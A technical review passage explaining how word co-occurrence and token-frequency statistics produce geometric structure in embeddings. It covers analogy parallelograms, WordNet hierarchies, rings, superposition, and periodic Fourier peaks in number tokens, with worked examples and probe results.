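Months, years, places and stars all have positions on a line, a circle or a surface. Many relations between words don't give them such positions. A king differs from a queen in one yes-or-no respect, and a daisy is a kind of flower, which is a kind of plant. If the counting theory is right, it should predict that such words don't form a ring, and what shape they form instead. Researchers have derived that shape for paired attributes and for "is-a" relations.

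### Parallelograms from yes-or-no attributes

Korchinski and colleagues explain analogies with a model in which each word has d attributes, such as royal or female, that take the value +1 or −1. Each attribute independently raises or lowers the chance that two words occur together. In the simplest version, where both values are equally common, an attribute of strength s multiplies that chance by 1 + s if the words share its value and by 1 − s if they don't.

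Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. For two words with attribute values a and b,

PMI = constant + Σ β a b, with β = ½ log((1 + s) / (1 − s))

where the sum runs over the attributes. Sharing an attribute adds β to the PMI, and differing in it subtracts β. If the vocabulary contains a word for every combination of attributes, the attributes themselves are eigenvectors. The list with +1 for every royal word and −1 for every other word, for example, has the eigenvalue 2^d × β. After scaling, a word's coordinate for each attribute is simply +√β or −√β.

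If s is 0.5 for royalty and 0.2 for gender, the two values of β are 0.55 and 0.20. Then king is at (0.74, −0.45), queen at (0.74, 0.45), man at (−0.74, −0.45) and woman at (−0.74, 0.45). King minus man plus woman gives (0.74, 0.45), the position of queen. If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, the eigenvectors mix the attributes and the rectangle can tilt into a parallelogram, but the arithmetic remains exact.

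The logarithm is essential here because the plain ratio Pij / PiPj, which Korchinski and colleagues also analysed, has eigenvectors that include products of attributes. The product of royalty and gender is −1 for king, +1 for man, −1 for woman and +1 for queen, so king minus man plus woman gives −3, far from queen's +1. Such a product can also rank above a genuine attribute. Two attributes with s = 0.5 give a product of strength 0.25, which outranks a third attribute with s = 0.2. M* should largely avoid the problem because it is close enough to PMI.

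The researchers tested embeddings built from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words on 19,544 analogies in 13 families. Embeddings built from the logarithm of the ratio solved the analogies better than embeddings built from the ratio itself, and their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added. The researchers had added 0.01 to every ratio so that the logarithms would be finite. In simulations, the parallelograms also remained when the vocabulary lacked most combinations of attributes. With 12 attributes and only 15% of the possible words, which leaves about 2% of the table, the analogies still worked well.

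These tests use only counts and simulations. Karkada and colleagues cite work by Merullo and others, who found that language models use this kind of vector arithmetic to complete some relational tasks. Their finding makes the shape plausible in a large model, but it doesn't test whether β from the counts gives the right proportions.

### Branches that split from coarse to fine

The derivation for "is-a" relations comes from Nava and Wyart (2026), *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They took their hierarchy from WordNet, a database that links each English noun to more general and more specific ones. They assume that M* for two words is positive, depends only on the number of links between them in this hierarchy, and falls with each link.

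They checked the assumption on Wikipedia, keeping only WordNet nouns. The average M* fell roughly exponentially with distance, following 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance). The fit gives 0.57 for a word and its immediate parent, 0.17 for two words with the same parent and 0.01 for words four links apart. This means a parent and child occur together about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance, siblings about 1.2 times as often, and words four links apart hardly more often than chance. These are averages over thousands of pairs, and individual pairs vary.

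M* still fell with distance when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose common ancestor was equally deep. They made this comparison because words that are close together in the hierarchy also tend to have a more specific common ancestor, and that alone might make them occur together.

Swapping two sibling branches of a regular tree changes no distances, although a tree has no translation symmetry. For example, swapping plant and its descendants with animal and its descendants leaves the table unchanged. Multiplying the table by a list that is positive on the plant branch and negative, by the same amounts, on the animal branch gives zero for every word outside the two branches, because each of those words is equally far from both. Inside the branches, the result is again positive on one side and negative on the other. The eigenvectors therefore either separate two sibling branches or give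 the same value to all words at one level.

Nava and Wyart proved that a split high in the tree has a leading eigenvalue at least as large as that of a split lower down, because the table for a larger branch contains the table for a smaller one. Their fitted curve can be used to calculate these eigenvalues for seven words: organism, its children plant and animal, and their children flower, tree, bird and fish.

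| Component | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (all seven words have the same sign) | 3.47 |
| 2 | Plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish | 2.71 |
| 3 and 4 | Flower from tree, and bird from fish | 1.80 each |
| 5 | Organism from the four most specific words | 1.73 |

The remaining two eigenvalues are 1.20 and 1.06. The eigenvalue for flower and tree is the value of a word with itself minus the value for siblings, 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80. The eigenvalues of the third and fifth components are so close that modest noise in the counts could swap their order.

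The tie between components 3 and 4 can also be misleading. A plot of these two components alone puts flower and tree at opposite ends of one axis and bird and fish at opposite ends of the other. The four words form a square that could be mistaken for a ring of four, like the seasons, but their order around it has no meaning. A tie between two components is therefore not enough to show that a concept is cyclic.

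### The trees in word embeddings and in Gemma

To test the prediction on more than one example, Nava and Wyart sampled thousands of 15-word binary trees from WordNet. They used only nouns that are a single token for Gemma and filtered out ambiguous words, which left 11,735 nouns. Only 21 of these had enough descendants to be the root of such a tree.

For each tree and every k from 1 to 15, they compared the leading k predicted components with the leading k measured ones. They measured how much the spaces spanned by the two sets overlap, because tied components can rotate freely and need not match individually. The overlap is 1 for a perfect match and averages k/15 for a random set of directions.

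Embeddings computed from the Wikipedia counts overlapped with the prediction much more than embeddings with shuffled labels did. They also overlapped more than a stricter baseline that kept the same 15 vectors and shuffled only their places in the tree. The result held for most of the 144 nouns that could serve as the root of a seven-word tree. A power-law kernel also beat the baselines, so the test supports a kernel that falls with distance but gives little evidence about whether the fall is exponential.

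The prediction and these embeddings come from the same counts, as in the 17-million-word test of months. The test for trees is somewhat stronger, because a single curve with two fitted numbers had to fit every tree. But many of the sampled trees share words, so the thousands of trees provide far fewer independent tests.

For the test on a trained model, Nava and Wyart used the first version of Gemma 2B, which is older than the Gemma 2 2B in the month experiments. Its unembeddings, the vectors with which a model scores each possible next token, also matched the predicted components better than both baselines. In the middle-layer states of Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B, the match was much weaker but still above the baselines.

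This difference makes sense if pair counts are only part of what a large model learns. An unembedding is one fixed vector per token, much like a word2vec embedding, while a middle-layer state depends on the context and on how the model will use the word. The researchers gave the models a single capitalized word, such as "Animal", and did not search for a better prompt or layer, so the weak result could underestimate the structure in these layers.

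Park and colleagues had already proposed another explanation for the geometry of hierarchies, which is that a model needs to change "bird" to "fish" without changing "animal". The difference between a child's vector and its parent's vector should then be at right angles to the parent's vector, and in Gemma it nearly is. Nava and Wyart applied the same measurement to embeddings computed only from their fitted curve and also found angles close to 90°. Because both explanations predict almost the same angles, the right angles neither show nor rule out that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

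### How concepts compete for dimensions

A vocabulary includes words for seasons, genders and taxonomies, but an embedding has a limited number of dimensions. It keeps the components with the largest eigenvalues, whichever concept they belong to. Karkada and colleagues combined season with yes-or-no attributes in a model that can be used to calculate which concept receives dimensions first.

With N positions in the year and d attributes, the model has N × 2^d words. The 2^d words at each position multiply the eigenvalue of a seasonal wave by 2^d, as before, and the attribute terms cancel because every word with an attribute has a counterpart without it. An attribute's list of +1s and −1s keeps only its own term, which appears once for every word. The eigenvalues are therefore

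seasonal wave: 2^d × μ

attribute: N × 2^d × β

where μ is the eigenvalue the wave would have in a table of N purely seasonal words.

Suppose the seasonal term is c cos(2πx/12), with x in months, and N is 12. Then μ is 12 × c/2. The eigenvalues for the ring and for an attribute both contain the factor N × 2^d, so the ring outranks the attribute when c/2 is greater than β. With c = 0.4 and a 48-word vocabulary that includes two attributes, the attribute with β = 0.25 comes first, then the ring, then the attribute with β = 0.15.

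| Component | Eigenvalue | Twelve months with the same attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute with β = 0.25 | 48 × 0.25 = 12 | All at one point |
| One seasonal wave | 4 × 12 × 0.2 = 9.6 | On a line |
| The other seasonal wave | 9.6 | On a ring |
| Attribute with β = 0.15 | 48 × 0.15 = 7.2 | On the same ring |

The last column gives the shape after adding each component to those above it. A two-dimensional embedding can include only one of the two seasonal waves, so the ring collapses to a line. If that wave peaks in January, February coincides with December and April with October. The two waves are tied, so the model does not determine which one is kept. In real text, this would depend on small irregularities.

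In this example, season affects co-occurrence more than the stronger attribute does. Words from the same time of year occur together e^0.8, or 2.2, times as often as words from opposite times of year. Words that share the attribute occur together e^0.5, or 1.6, times as often as words that differ in it. The attribute still comes first because its strength is all in one component, while season's is split between two.

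Even a strong concept can rank low if few words take part in it. In the model every word has a season, but in real text most words have little or none. If only a share f of the vocabulary is seasonal, each wave's eigenvalue is multiplied by f, and the ring ranks above an attribute that applies to every word only if f × c/2 is greater than β. With a tenth of the words seasonal and c = 0.4, the threshold is 0.02. The universal attribute would then come first even if words that share it were only about 4% more likely to occur together than words that differ in it. This would explain why broad topics dominate the leading components of the whole Wikipedia table.

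Noise limits how small a detectable eigenvalue can be. Korchinski and colleagues calculated that independent noise with standard deviation σ in each cell of a table for V words produces eigenvalues up to about 2σ√V. For 25,000 words and σ = 0.5, that is 158, and a ring with c = 0.4 would need about 800 seasonal words to exceed it. In the Wikipedia counts, Karkada and colleagues found that most eigenvalues cluster around zero, with a steep drop at the cluster's edge. They interpret the many larger eigenvalues beyond that edge as meaningful signals. They also argue that word embeddings with few dimensions gave better maps of US states because extra dimensions add lower-ranked components, which carry other signals and noise.

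### When a network shares its dimensions

A linear model does best by keeping only the largest eigenvalues. Neural networks have nonlinear steps and can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied it in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). When features were independent and equally important, the networks spread them out like the corners of a regular solid, which reduces interference between them. Correlated features sometimes merged into one, which Elhage and colleagues compare to principal component analysis.

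Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the exercise with the correlations of real text. They represented each block of 20 lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, marking which of 10,000 common words appear in it. The words exclude function words such as "the". They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses the list into m numbers and rebuilds it. A final step sets negative outputs to zero.

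When the network rebuilds the entry for one word, every other word in the passage contributes in proportion to the dot product of the two vectors. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a positive contribution from one to the other helps the reconstruction. If words were independent, these contributions would be noise that the network had to filter out. With 1,000 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the twelve months formed a ring in calendar order, and "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they occur with.

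The result depended on how much room the network had. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues gave an autoencoder 12 artificial features whose correlations form a cycle, like those of the months, and varied m:

- Below 6 dimensions, the features formed the ring that principal component analysis gives.
- From 6 to 10 dimensions, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. One member of a pair pushes the other's output below zero, and the final step removes the error.
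- With 12 dimensions, each feature had a direction to itself, and the ring was gone.

The correlations were the same throughout, but they produce the ring only when the network is short of dimensions, so the counts alone cannot fully explain a shape. A linear autoencoder without the final step kept the leading principal components at every size, as the eigenvalue rule predicts.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also favours the ring. Storing d features separately requires a total squared weight of about d, whereas projecting them onto m principal components requires only m. In the text experiment, words clustered by meaning with 200 dimensions and less so with 800, but Prieto and colleagues restored the clusters by adding weight decay. Developers often train language models with this penalty and far more tokens than dimensions (Gemma 2 2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,304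 dimensions). Both conditions favour rings, although the autoencoder rebuilds lists of words rather than predicting text.

The autoencoder may also rank concepts differently from M*. It minimizes the plain squared error on the presence of each word, so common words count for more than rare ones, while M* divides out word frequency. Prieto and colleagues also accept that some structured shapes arise without any correlation between features, and they explain these shapes by distinguishing features that code for the presence of something from features that code for a value.

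The two waves of a ring are tied, so no direction in the ring's plane is more natural than another. This complicates the search for such shapes in large models, because sparse autoencoders, the usual tool, look for separate directions. A single feature need not correspond to the sine or the cosine. Bhalla and colleagues study this problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), where "manifold" means a smooth curve or surface such as the ring.

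The ranking of different concepts is the least tested part of the theory. Karkada and colleagues derived their combined model without testing it on data. Nava and Wyart's Gemma experiment comes closest to a test in a pretrained model, because the overlap depends on the order of the components. But it covers only the order within trees of 15 words, so it cannot show whether the split between plants and animals comes before or after the season of the year.

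A direct test would be to train several models on the same text, each with a different number of dimensions. The counts for the whole vocabulary would give each concept's rank in advance. In the narrowest models, a low-ranking ring should appear as a line or not at all. Superposition would blur the width at which each concept appears, so the order in which the concepts appear would be a better test.

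## Number tokens: periods 2, 5 and 10 from token frequency alone

Number embeddings in language models contain strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A kernel that falls steadily with distance doesn't predict these waves, because numbers lie on a line, as years do, and such a kernel should give them slow waves and very little variance at short periods. The counting theory could explain the short periods, since 10, 20 and 30 may well occur together more often than 10, 21 and 33. A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve pairs of words, is that people write round numbers more often than other numbers.

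### Turning embeddings into a spectrum

To find such waves, researchers list the embeddings e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on up to e(N − 1) and apply the discrete Fourier transform. For a wave that completes k cycles over the N numbers, and so has period N/k, the transform is

F(k) = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) × [cos(2πkn/N) − i sin(2πkn/N)]

The formula multiplies each embedding by the value of the wave at that number and adds up the products. If a coordinate of the embeddings rises and falls in step with the wave, the sum is large; otherwise the products mostly cancel. The imaginary unit i keeps the cosine and sine parts separate. Squaring both parts and adding the squares over all coordinates gives the power at that period. A spectral peak is a period with much more power than its neighbours.

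*A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* (Teplica, 2023) reports the pattern without computing a full spectrum. Distil-GPT2 has six layers and a separate token for each number from 0 to 361. Its first ten principal components all had a period-10 pattern on top of a slower drift, and much of that pattern consisted of spikes at multiples of 10.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) computed the spectrum for the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2 XL and found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. They found similar peaks in other pretrained models. When they trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on addition problems alone, the peaks did not appear, so they concluded that models acquire them from ordinary text.

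### Peaks without a model

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for the peaks in a wide range of systems. It found them in Transformers, the design behind GPT, Llama and DeepSeek-V3, and in Mamba, which replaces the Transformer's attention mechanism with a running internal state. It also found them in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a single vector.

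*Convergent Evolution* also repeated the analysis without a model, using only the count of each number token in the training text as that number's "embedding". The spectrum of these counts had the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The project page calls the peaks "a weak diagnostic" of what a model has learned.

Linguists had already measured the preference for round numbers that produces these counts. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that size and roundness both affect how often a number occurs. *Rounding and magnitude* reports that, in two large English corpora, round numbers are more overrepresented among larger numbers. An older analysis of web pages, *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, also identifies multiples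 of 10 and 5 as round.

### One preference, five peaks

A model can have peaks at several periods without having learned several things about numbers. For example, suppose each number from 0 to 19 occurs once, except 0 and 10, which occur three times.

A constant adds nothing to any wave, so we can subtract 1 from every count. That leaves 2 at the numbers 0 and 10 and zero elsewhere. A wave that completes an even number of cycles has the same value at 0 and 10, so the two contributions add up to 4. Dividing by √20 and squaring gives a power of 16/20, or 0.8. A wave with an odd number of cycles has opposite values at 0 and 10, so the contributions cancel and the power is zero.

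| Period | Cycles from 0 to 19 | Power when 0 and 10 have count 3 | Power when 5 and 15 also have count 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 10/3 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 20, 20/3, 4, 20/7, 20/9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0 | 0 |

A preference for multiples of 10 alone produces five equal peaks. The peak at period 2 appears because both favoured numbers are even, although 2, 4, 6 and 8 are no more common than 1, 3, 7 and 9.

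The last column adds a weaker preference for numbers ending in 5, which strengthens the peaks at periods 5 and 2.5 and weakens the other three. Each peak's height therefore depends on the whole pattern of last digits, and no peak corresponds to a separate preference.

The example is too simple to match real embeddings closely. It gives period 10/3 as much power as period 10, but Zhou and colleagues did not list 10/3 among their peaks. A smoother pattern would give the longer period more power. For instance, if numbers ending in 1 and 9 also had a small excess, the power at 10 would rise and the power at 10/3 would fall.

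### How token frequency reaches an embedding

In the counting theory, M* divides out how common each word is, so token frequency should have little effect on an embedding built from M*. Large language models don't divide it out. To predict the next token well, a model has to give "10" a higher probability than "13" in most contexts. It scores each token with that token's unembedding vector, so part of the vector probably reflects how common the token is. If that part is the logarithm of the token's count times a fixed direction, the peaks in the counts also appear in the embeddings.

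*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of GPT-2's longest unembedding vectors belong to rare tokens, which is some direct evidence that token frequency affects these vectors. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the length of a number's embedding can depend on how often the number occurs.

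Token frequency is unlikely to be the only source. Fu and colleagues also found clear peaks in word2vec and in a table of positive PMI values, and PMI divides out token frequency. Those peaks probably come from co-occurrence, since round numbers appear in different contexts from other numbers. For example, "about 200" is a more natural phrase than "about 197". The two sources overlap in a trained model, and separating them requires training on altered text.

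### What a peak measures

A peak would matter more if it meant that a model could read a number's last digit, or whether it is odd or even, from the embedding. Fu and colleagues tested this with linear probes. For each T, they trained a logistic regression to classify number tokens by their residue mod T and tested it on held-out numbers. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa so that results for 2 and 10 classes are comparable.

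The Fourier spectrum and the probe are related, but only partly. A wave that repeats every T numbers has the same value at every member of a residue class. The same is true of waves with periods T/2, T/3 and so on. At those periods, the Fourier sum therefore depends only on the total for each class, and the differences between members of the same class cancel out. Write Φ(T) for the combined power of all these waves. When T divides N, Fu and colleagues show that

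average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean = Φ(T) / N

The numbers 0 to 19 provide a check. The mean count is 3 for numbers ending in 0 and 1 for each of the other nine last digits, so the overall mean is 1.2. The average squared distance of the ten class means from the overall mean is (1.8² + 9 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.36. Φ(10) has nine terms of 0.8, because every wave appears twice in the transform except the one with period 2. Their sum divided by 20 is 7.2/20, which is also 0.36.

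This identity has two gaps. One is that Φ(T) is a total, so it can be large when one class stands apart and all the others coincide. In the 20 counts, for example, the members of each class agree perfectly, but nothing distinguishes 3 from 7. The best possible classifier recognizes 0 and 10 and has to guess the same digit for all the other numbers, so it gets 4 of the 20 right, a kappa of 11%.

Φ(T) also doesn't measure the spread within classes. If members of the same class are far apart, the classes can overlap even if their means are very different.

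### A tall peak that no probe can use

Fu and colleagues made the second gap precise with an artificial embedding that has only one coordinate:

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × floor(n/T)

Here floor(n/T) is n divided by T, rounded down. For T = 10, the formula multiplies the last digit by A and the rest of the number by B, so 347 is at 7A + 34B. The B term has the same average in every residue class, so Φ(10) depends only on A. Changing B changes the spread within each class but not the distances between the class means.

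For the numbers 0 to 999 with A = 5, the power at period 10 is about (10A/B)² times the power at neighbouring periods.

| B | Φ(10)/N | Power at period 10, relative to its neighbours | Best accuracy of a linear classifier for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 206 | about 2.8 million | 100% |
| 5 | 206 | about 100 | at most 10.9% |
| 50 | 206 | about 1 (no peak) | at most 10.9% |

When B is 0.03, nine cuts separate the ten final digits perfectly. For example, the numbers ending in 7 all lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40.

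When B is 5, ten numbers, including 347, 356 and 365, share position 205, and each has a different last digit. The 1,000 numbers occupy only 109 positions. No classifier can distinguish numbers at the same position, so it can get the last digit right for at most one number at each, or 109 in total, compared with 100 by guessing. The peak is nevertheless about 100 times as high as its surroundings.

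The proof by Fu and colleagues makes B larger than 9A, as in the last row. With B = 50 the formula reduces to e(n) = 5n, a number line. The last digits repeat in order along the line, and a linear classifier fails because it can cut the line into at most ten stretches. But the spectrum of a number line is smooth, with no visible peak at period 10. Strictly, the proof shows that high power does not guarantee a working probe, which is weaker than showing that a visible peak does not guarantee one. High power is also easy to produce, since multiplying every embedding by 10 multiplies the power by 100 without changing any probe's accuracy. The middle row has a visible peak and a failing probe, so the conclusion still holds.

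The construction works only because both terms lie along the same line. On the project page, Fu and colleagues describe A and B as vectors on independent axes, in which case a probe could ignore the B axis and read the last digit perfectly. Whether a peak is usable therefore depends on whether the spread within classes lies in the same directions as the differences between classes. The spectrum doesn't show this because it sums power over all coordinates.

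### The LSTM and the Transformer

Fu and colleagues found the same failure in a trained network. They trained several models on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using the Llama 3 tokenizer, which gives every number from 0 to 999 its own token. The models included a Transformer with 320 million parameters and an LSTM (long short-term memory network) with 232 million. An LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. All the systems in the table below have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

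| System | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer, Muon optimizer | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent design), Muon optimizer | 78% |
| Transformer, AdamW optimizer | 72% |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39% |
| word2vec | 29% |
| Positive PMI table | 27% |
| LSTM, AdamW optimizer | near 0 |
| Raw token counts | near 0 |

The LSTM has more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its probe performs at chance. The usual comparison, a kappa of 85 for the Transformer against about 0 for the LSTM, slightly exaggerates the effect of the architecture, because the best Transformer was trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, and the LSTM with AdamW. With AdamW, the Transformer's kappa is 72, still far above the LSTM's.

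To explain it, Fu and colleagues used Fisher's discriminant, which is the variance between classes divided by the variance within them, measured along the direction where this ratio is largest. The LSTM's value is about a hundredth of the Transformer's. Its within-class variance is about 8,600 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest. Under the bounds that Fu and colleagues derive, this means the discriminant can vary by a factor of up to 9 × 8,600, or roughly 77,000, even if one knows both the power at period 10 and the smallest within-class variance. These figures also depend on how one reduces the number of coordinates, which is necessary because the embeddings have 1,024 coordinates and there are only 1,000 numbers.

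The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw counts, so Fu and colleagues suggest that its number embeddings contain little beyond token frequency. This would also explain the lopsidedness. Counts fall as numbers get larger and jump at round numbers, and an embedding that stores only the count must represent both changes along the same line. The same happens in the artificial example, where B corresponds to the general decline and A to the jumps.

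Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 did not help, but adding residual connections did. These connections add each layer's input to its output. With them, the ratio of largest to smallest variance fell from about 8,600 to about 1,000, and kappa rose to 85 for odd and even numbers and to 39 for last digits.

In large pretrained models, the spectral peaks and the probe results are consistent. Fu and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and kappa was at least 98 for mod 2, mod 5 and mod 10 in all of them. Inferring from the peaks that a model encodes last digits would be correct for these eight models but wrong for the LSTM, and the spectrum alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

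A model doesn't necessarily use the waves that can be read from it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses them by fine-tuning it on addition and then filtering waves out of its layers' outputs. Removing all waves with periods of about 10 or less cut accuracy from 99.7% to 27.1%. When they filtered only the attention layers, most errors were less than 6, because the model could still estimate the rough size of the sum. So this model relies on short-period waves to get the exact answer. The test concerns waves inside the network during addition and doesn't show that the waves in the embeddings first arose for that purpose.

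### Readable without a peak

The theorem of Fu and colleagues also states that if Φ(T) is zero, no linear probe can classify numbers mod T above chance. They correctly argue that zero power makes all the class means equal, but their inference that a linear probe then has no usable information is not quite correct.

If the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the one-coordinate embeddings −1, 0, 1 and 0, the even and odd numbers both have a mean embedding of 0, so the power at period 2 is zero. A classifier that labels everything above 0.5 as even and everything below it as odd still gets 1, 2 and 3 right and only 0 wrong, for an accuracy of 75% and a kappa of 50%.

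The accuracy can be even higher. If, among 1,000 numbers, all the odd ones are at 0, 499 of the even ones are at 1 and the last even one is at −499, the class means and the period-2 power are the same as before: the means are equal and the power is zero. The same threshold then classifies 999 of the 1,000 numbers correctly.

The claim does hold for probes whose training depends on class means. *LEACE* (2023), which develops a method for deleting a concept from embeddings, proves that the class means are equal exactly when no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that replacing every embedding with its class mean never increases a linear predictor's average loss. If all the means are the same, every number then has the same embedding, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant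 guess.

Logistic regression uses a convex loss, so on the four numbers it fits a slope of zero and gives every number a 50% chance of being even. It never settles on the threshold at 0.5, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes. A logistic curve with slope 2 that crosses 50% at 0.5 has an average loss of 1.00, against 0.69 for the constant guess, and most of that loss comes from the one number it gets wrong. He, Li and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for medical images in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Equal group means force a fully fitted logistic probe to give a constant output on its training data, but they don't make every linear score uninformative.

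Fu and colleagues used logistic regression, so the gap in the theorem does not affect their results. It affects what one may conclude from a flat spectrum, which rules out a logistic probe but not a simple boundary that a model might apply in some other way. A period can also have nonzero power without a visible peak. In Llama-3-8B, a probe recovers n mod 3 with a kappa of 99.8, although the peaks shared by all the models are at 2, 5 and 10. The class means mod 3 must therefore differ, and even a small difference is enough for the probe if the members of each class are close together.

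Kappa also depends on the shape of the classes. In the Transformer that Fu and colleagues trained, kappa is 85 for the last digit but only 64 for n mod 5, even though the last digit determines n mod 5. Converting the last-digit probe's answers into remainders would give a kappa of at least 84. The direct probe does worse because it has to put numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 8 into one convex region. This is impossible if the two groups are far apart with other digits between them, just as no single cut separates the points −1 and 1 from 0. A low kappa can therefore result from how the experimenter grouped the numbers and not from a lack of information.

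Kappa can be negative, as it is for n mod 7 in Llama-3-8B, where a value of about −10 means the probe is wrong more often than a random guess. This is probably because the nearest neighbours of a number such as 50 are 49, 51, 40 and 60, and none of these has the same remainder mod 7. A probe that has not seen 50 classifies it from its neighbours, which are always in the wrong class.

### Random word pieces

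If peaks are easy to produce, ordinary tokens might have them too. To check this, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, used the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They compared the number tokens with 1,000 random word pieces shared by all the models. For both sets, they computed principal components, applied the Fourier transform and ranked the waves by strength.

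The spectrum of the random word pieces was also concentrated in a few waves. This is surprising because word pieces have no natural order, and a list in arbitrary order should have a roughly flat spectrum. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the sampling is the cause, since a piece that appears in several vocabularies has to be fairly common. The order of the list could also matter. Tokenizers tend to number common tokens first, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports a rank correlation of −0.725 between GPT-2's token numbers and token frequency in web text. A sample listed in vocabulary order would run from common to rare, and that trend alone would strengthen the slowest waves. Shuffling the list before the transform would show whether the order matters.

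Numbers have far more of their power concentrated in a few waves than random pieces do. Their strongest waves are also much more consistent across models. The 63 strongest waves for numbers were the same in all eight models, and random pieces did not come close to this. Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 because it was the largest set with a perfect match, which makes the result look slightly stronger than it is. Beyond about 250 waves, random pieces were more consistent across models than numbers.

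Štefánik and colleagues present this agreement as a sign that models converge on a shared representation of numbers. Rounded numbers in text could explain much of it. Among the numbers 0 to 999, a preference for multiples of 100 alone puts equal power into 50 waves, with periods 100, 50, 33.3 and so on down to 2, just as a preference for multiples of 10 produced five peaks in the small example. Models trained on similar web text would then learn the same waves. One could check this directly by ranking the waves in the raw token counts and seeing how many of the 63 are among the strongest.

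## Number tokens: retraining on altered text

A spectral peak requires only that some numbers occur more often than others, but a linear probe needs something more to separate residue classes. To find out what, Fu and colleagues trained the same Transformer ten times, once in the ordinary way and nine times with one property of the text or of the attention window changed. After each run they measured how well a linear probe recovers a number's remainder from its embedding. Karkada and colleagues had deleted the month pairs only from a table of counts, whereas these results all come from networks trained to predict the next token.

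### Four kinds of alteration

The Transformer has 320 million parameters, 131 million of them in the embedding table. It uses this table both to read tokens and to score its predictions, so both tasks influence a number's embedding. The educational web text consists of roughly 9.4 billion tokens from the FineWeb-Edu collection. The model trains on this text once, in sequences of 1,024 tokens.

To break the link between numbers and words, Fu and colleagues left every word in place and replaced the numbers in each sequence with numbers that appeared one after another in other documents, keeping their order. "The 22nd of May" might become "the 340nd of May". The prices 10, 20, 30 from a list would stay in that order but appear in an unrelated article.

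To remove co-occurrence altogether, they replaced every number token with a random draw from the overall distribution of number tokens. The token 10 is as common as before, but the tokens around it are now unrelated to its value.

The other two alterations leave the text unchanged but restrict attention, the mechanism through which a Transformer uses earlier tokens. In one, the researchers split each sequence into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens and blocked attention between windows. With windows of 2, the model can learn only which token tends to follow which.

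For the other, they cut each sequence into segments with at most 1, 2 or 8 number tokens. Each cut falls halfway through the text between two numbers, so a number normally keeps some words on both sides. They also restarted the position count in every segment and dropped the predictions that would cross a boundary. A public model card for one of these runs, *convergent llama 300M muon isolate*, describes a stricter limit, under which "numbers cannot attend to context". The card's code examples load a model with "old" in its name, so the description may be of an earlier version of the experiment.

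### What is left of the last digit

The table gives Cohen's kappa, in percent, for three of the probes.

| Training | Odd or even | n mod 5 | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.1 | 63.5 | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 94.1 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 93.5 | 46.6 | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 89.6 | 36.1 | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 88.7 | 34.9 | 51.7 |
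| Windows of 4 tokens | 87.3 | 34.7 | 47.4 |
| At most 1 number per segment | 85.9 | 34.3 | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 71.7 | 29.7 | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 70.7 | 22.8 | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn at random | −5.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A kappa of 85.4 for the last digit means the probe identifies that digit correctly for 87% of numbers, compared with 10% for guessing. With swapped numbers, it gets 36%. But the Fourier spectrum hardly changes. All ten models have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, because every alteration preserves token frequency.

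The run with redrawn numbers also tests the counting theory. In the redrawn text, a word occurs equally often near 10 and near 13, relative to how common the two numbers are. All number tokens therefore have the same row in M*, apart from sampling noise, and the theory predicts that they all lie at one point, with no residue classes and no peaks. The Transformer has no usable residue classes, but it does have the peaks, which must come from token frequency.

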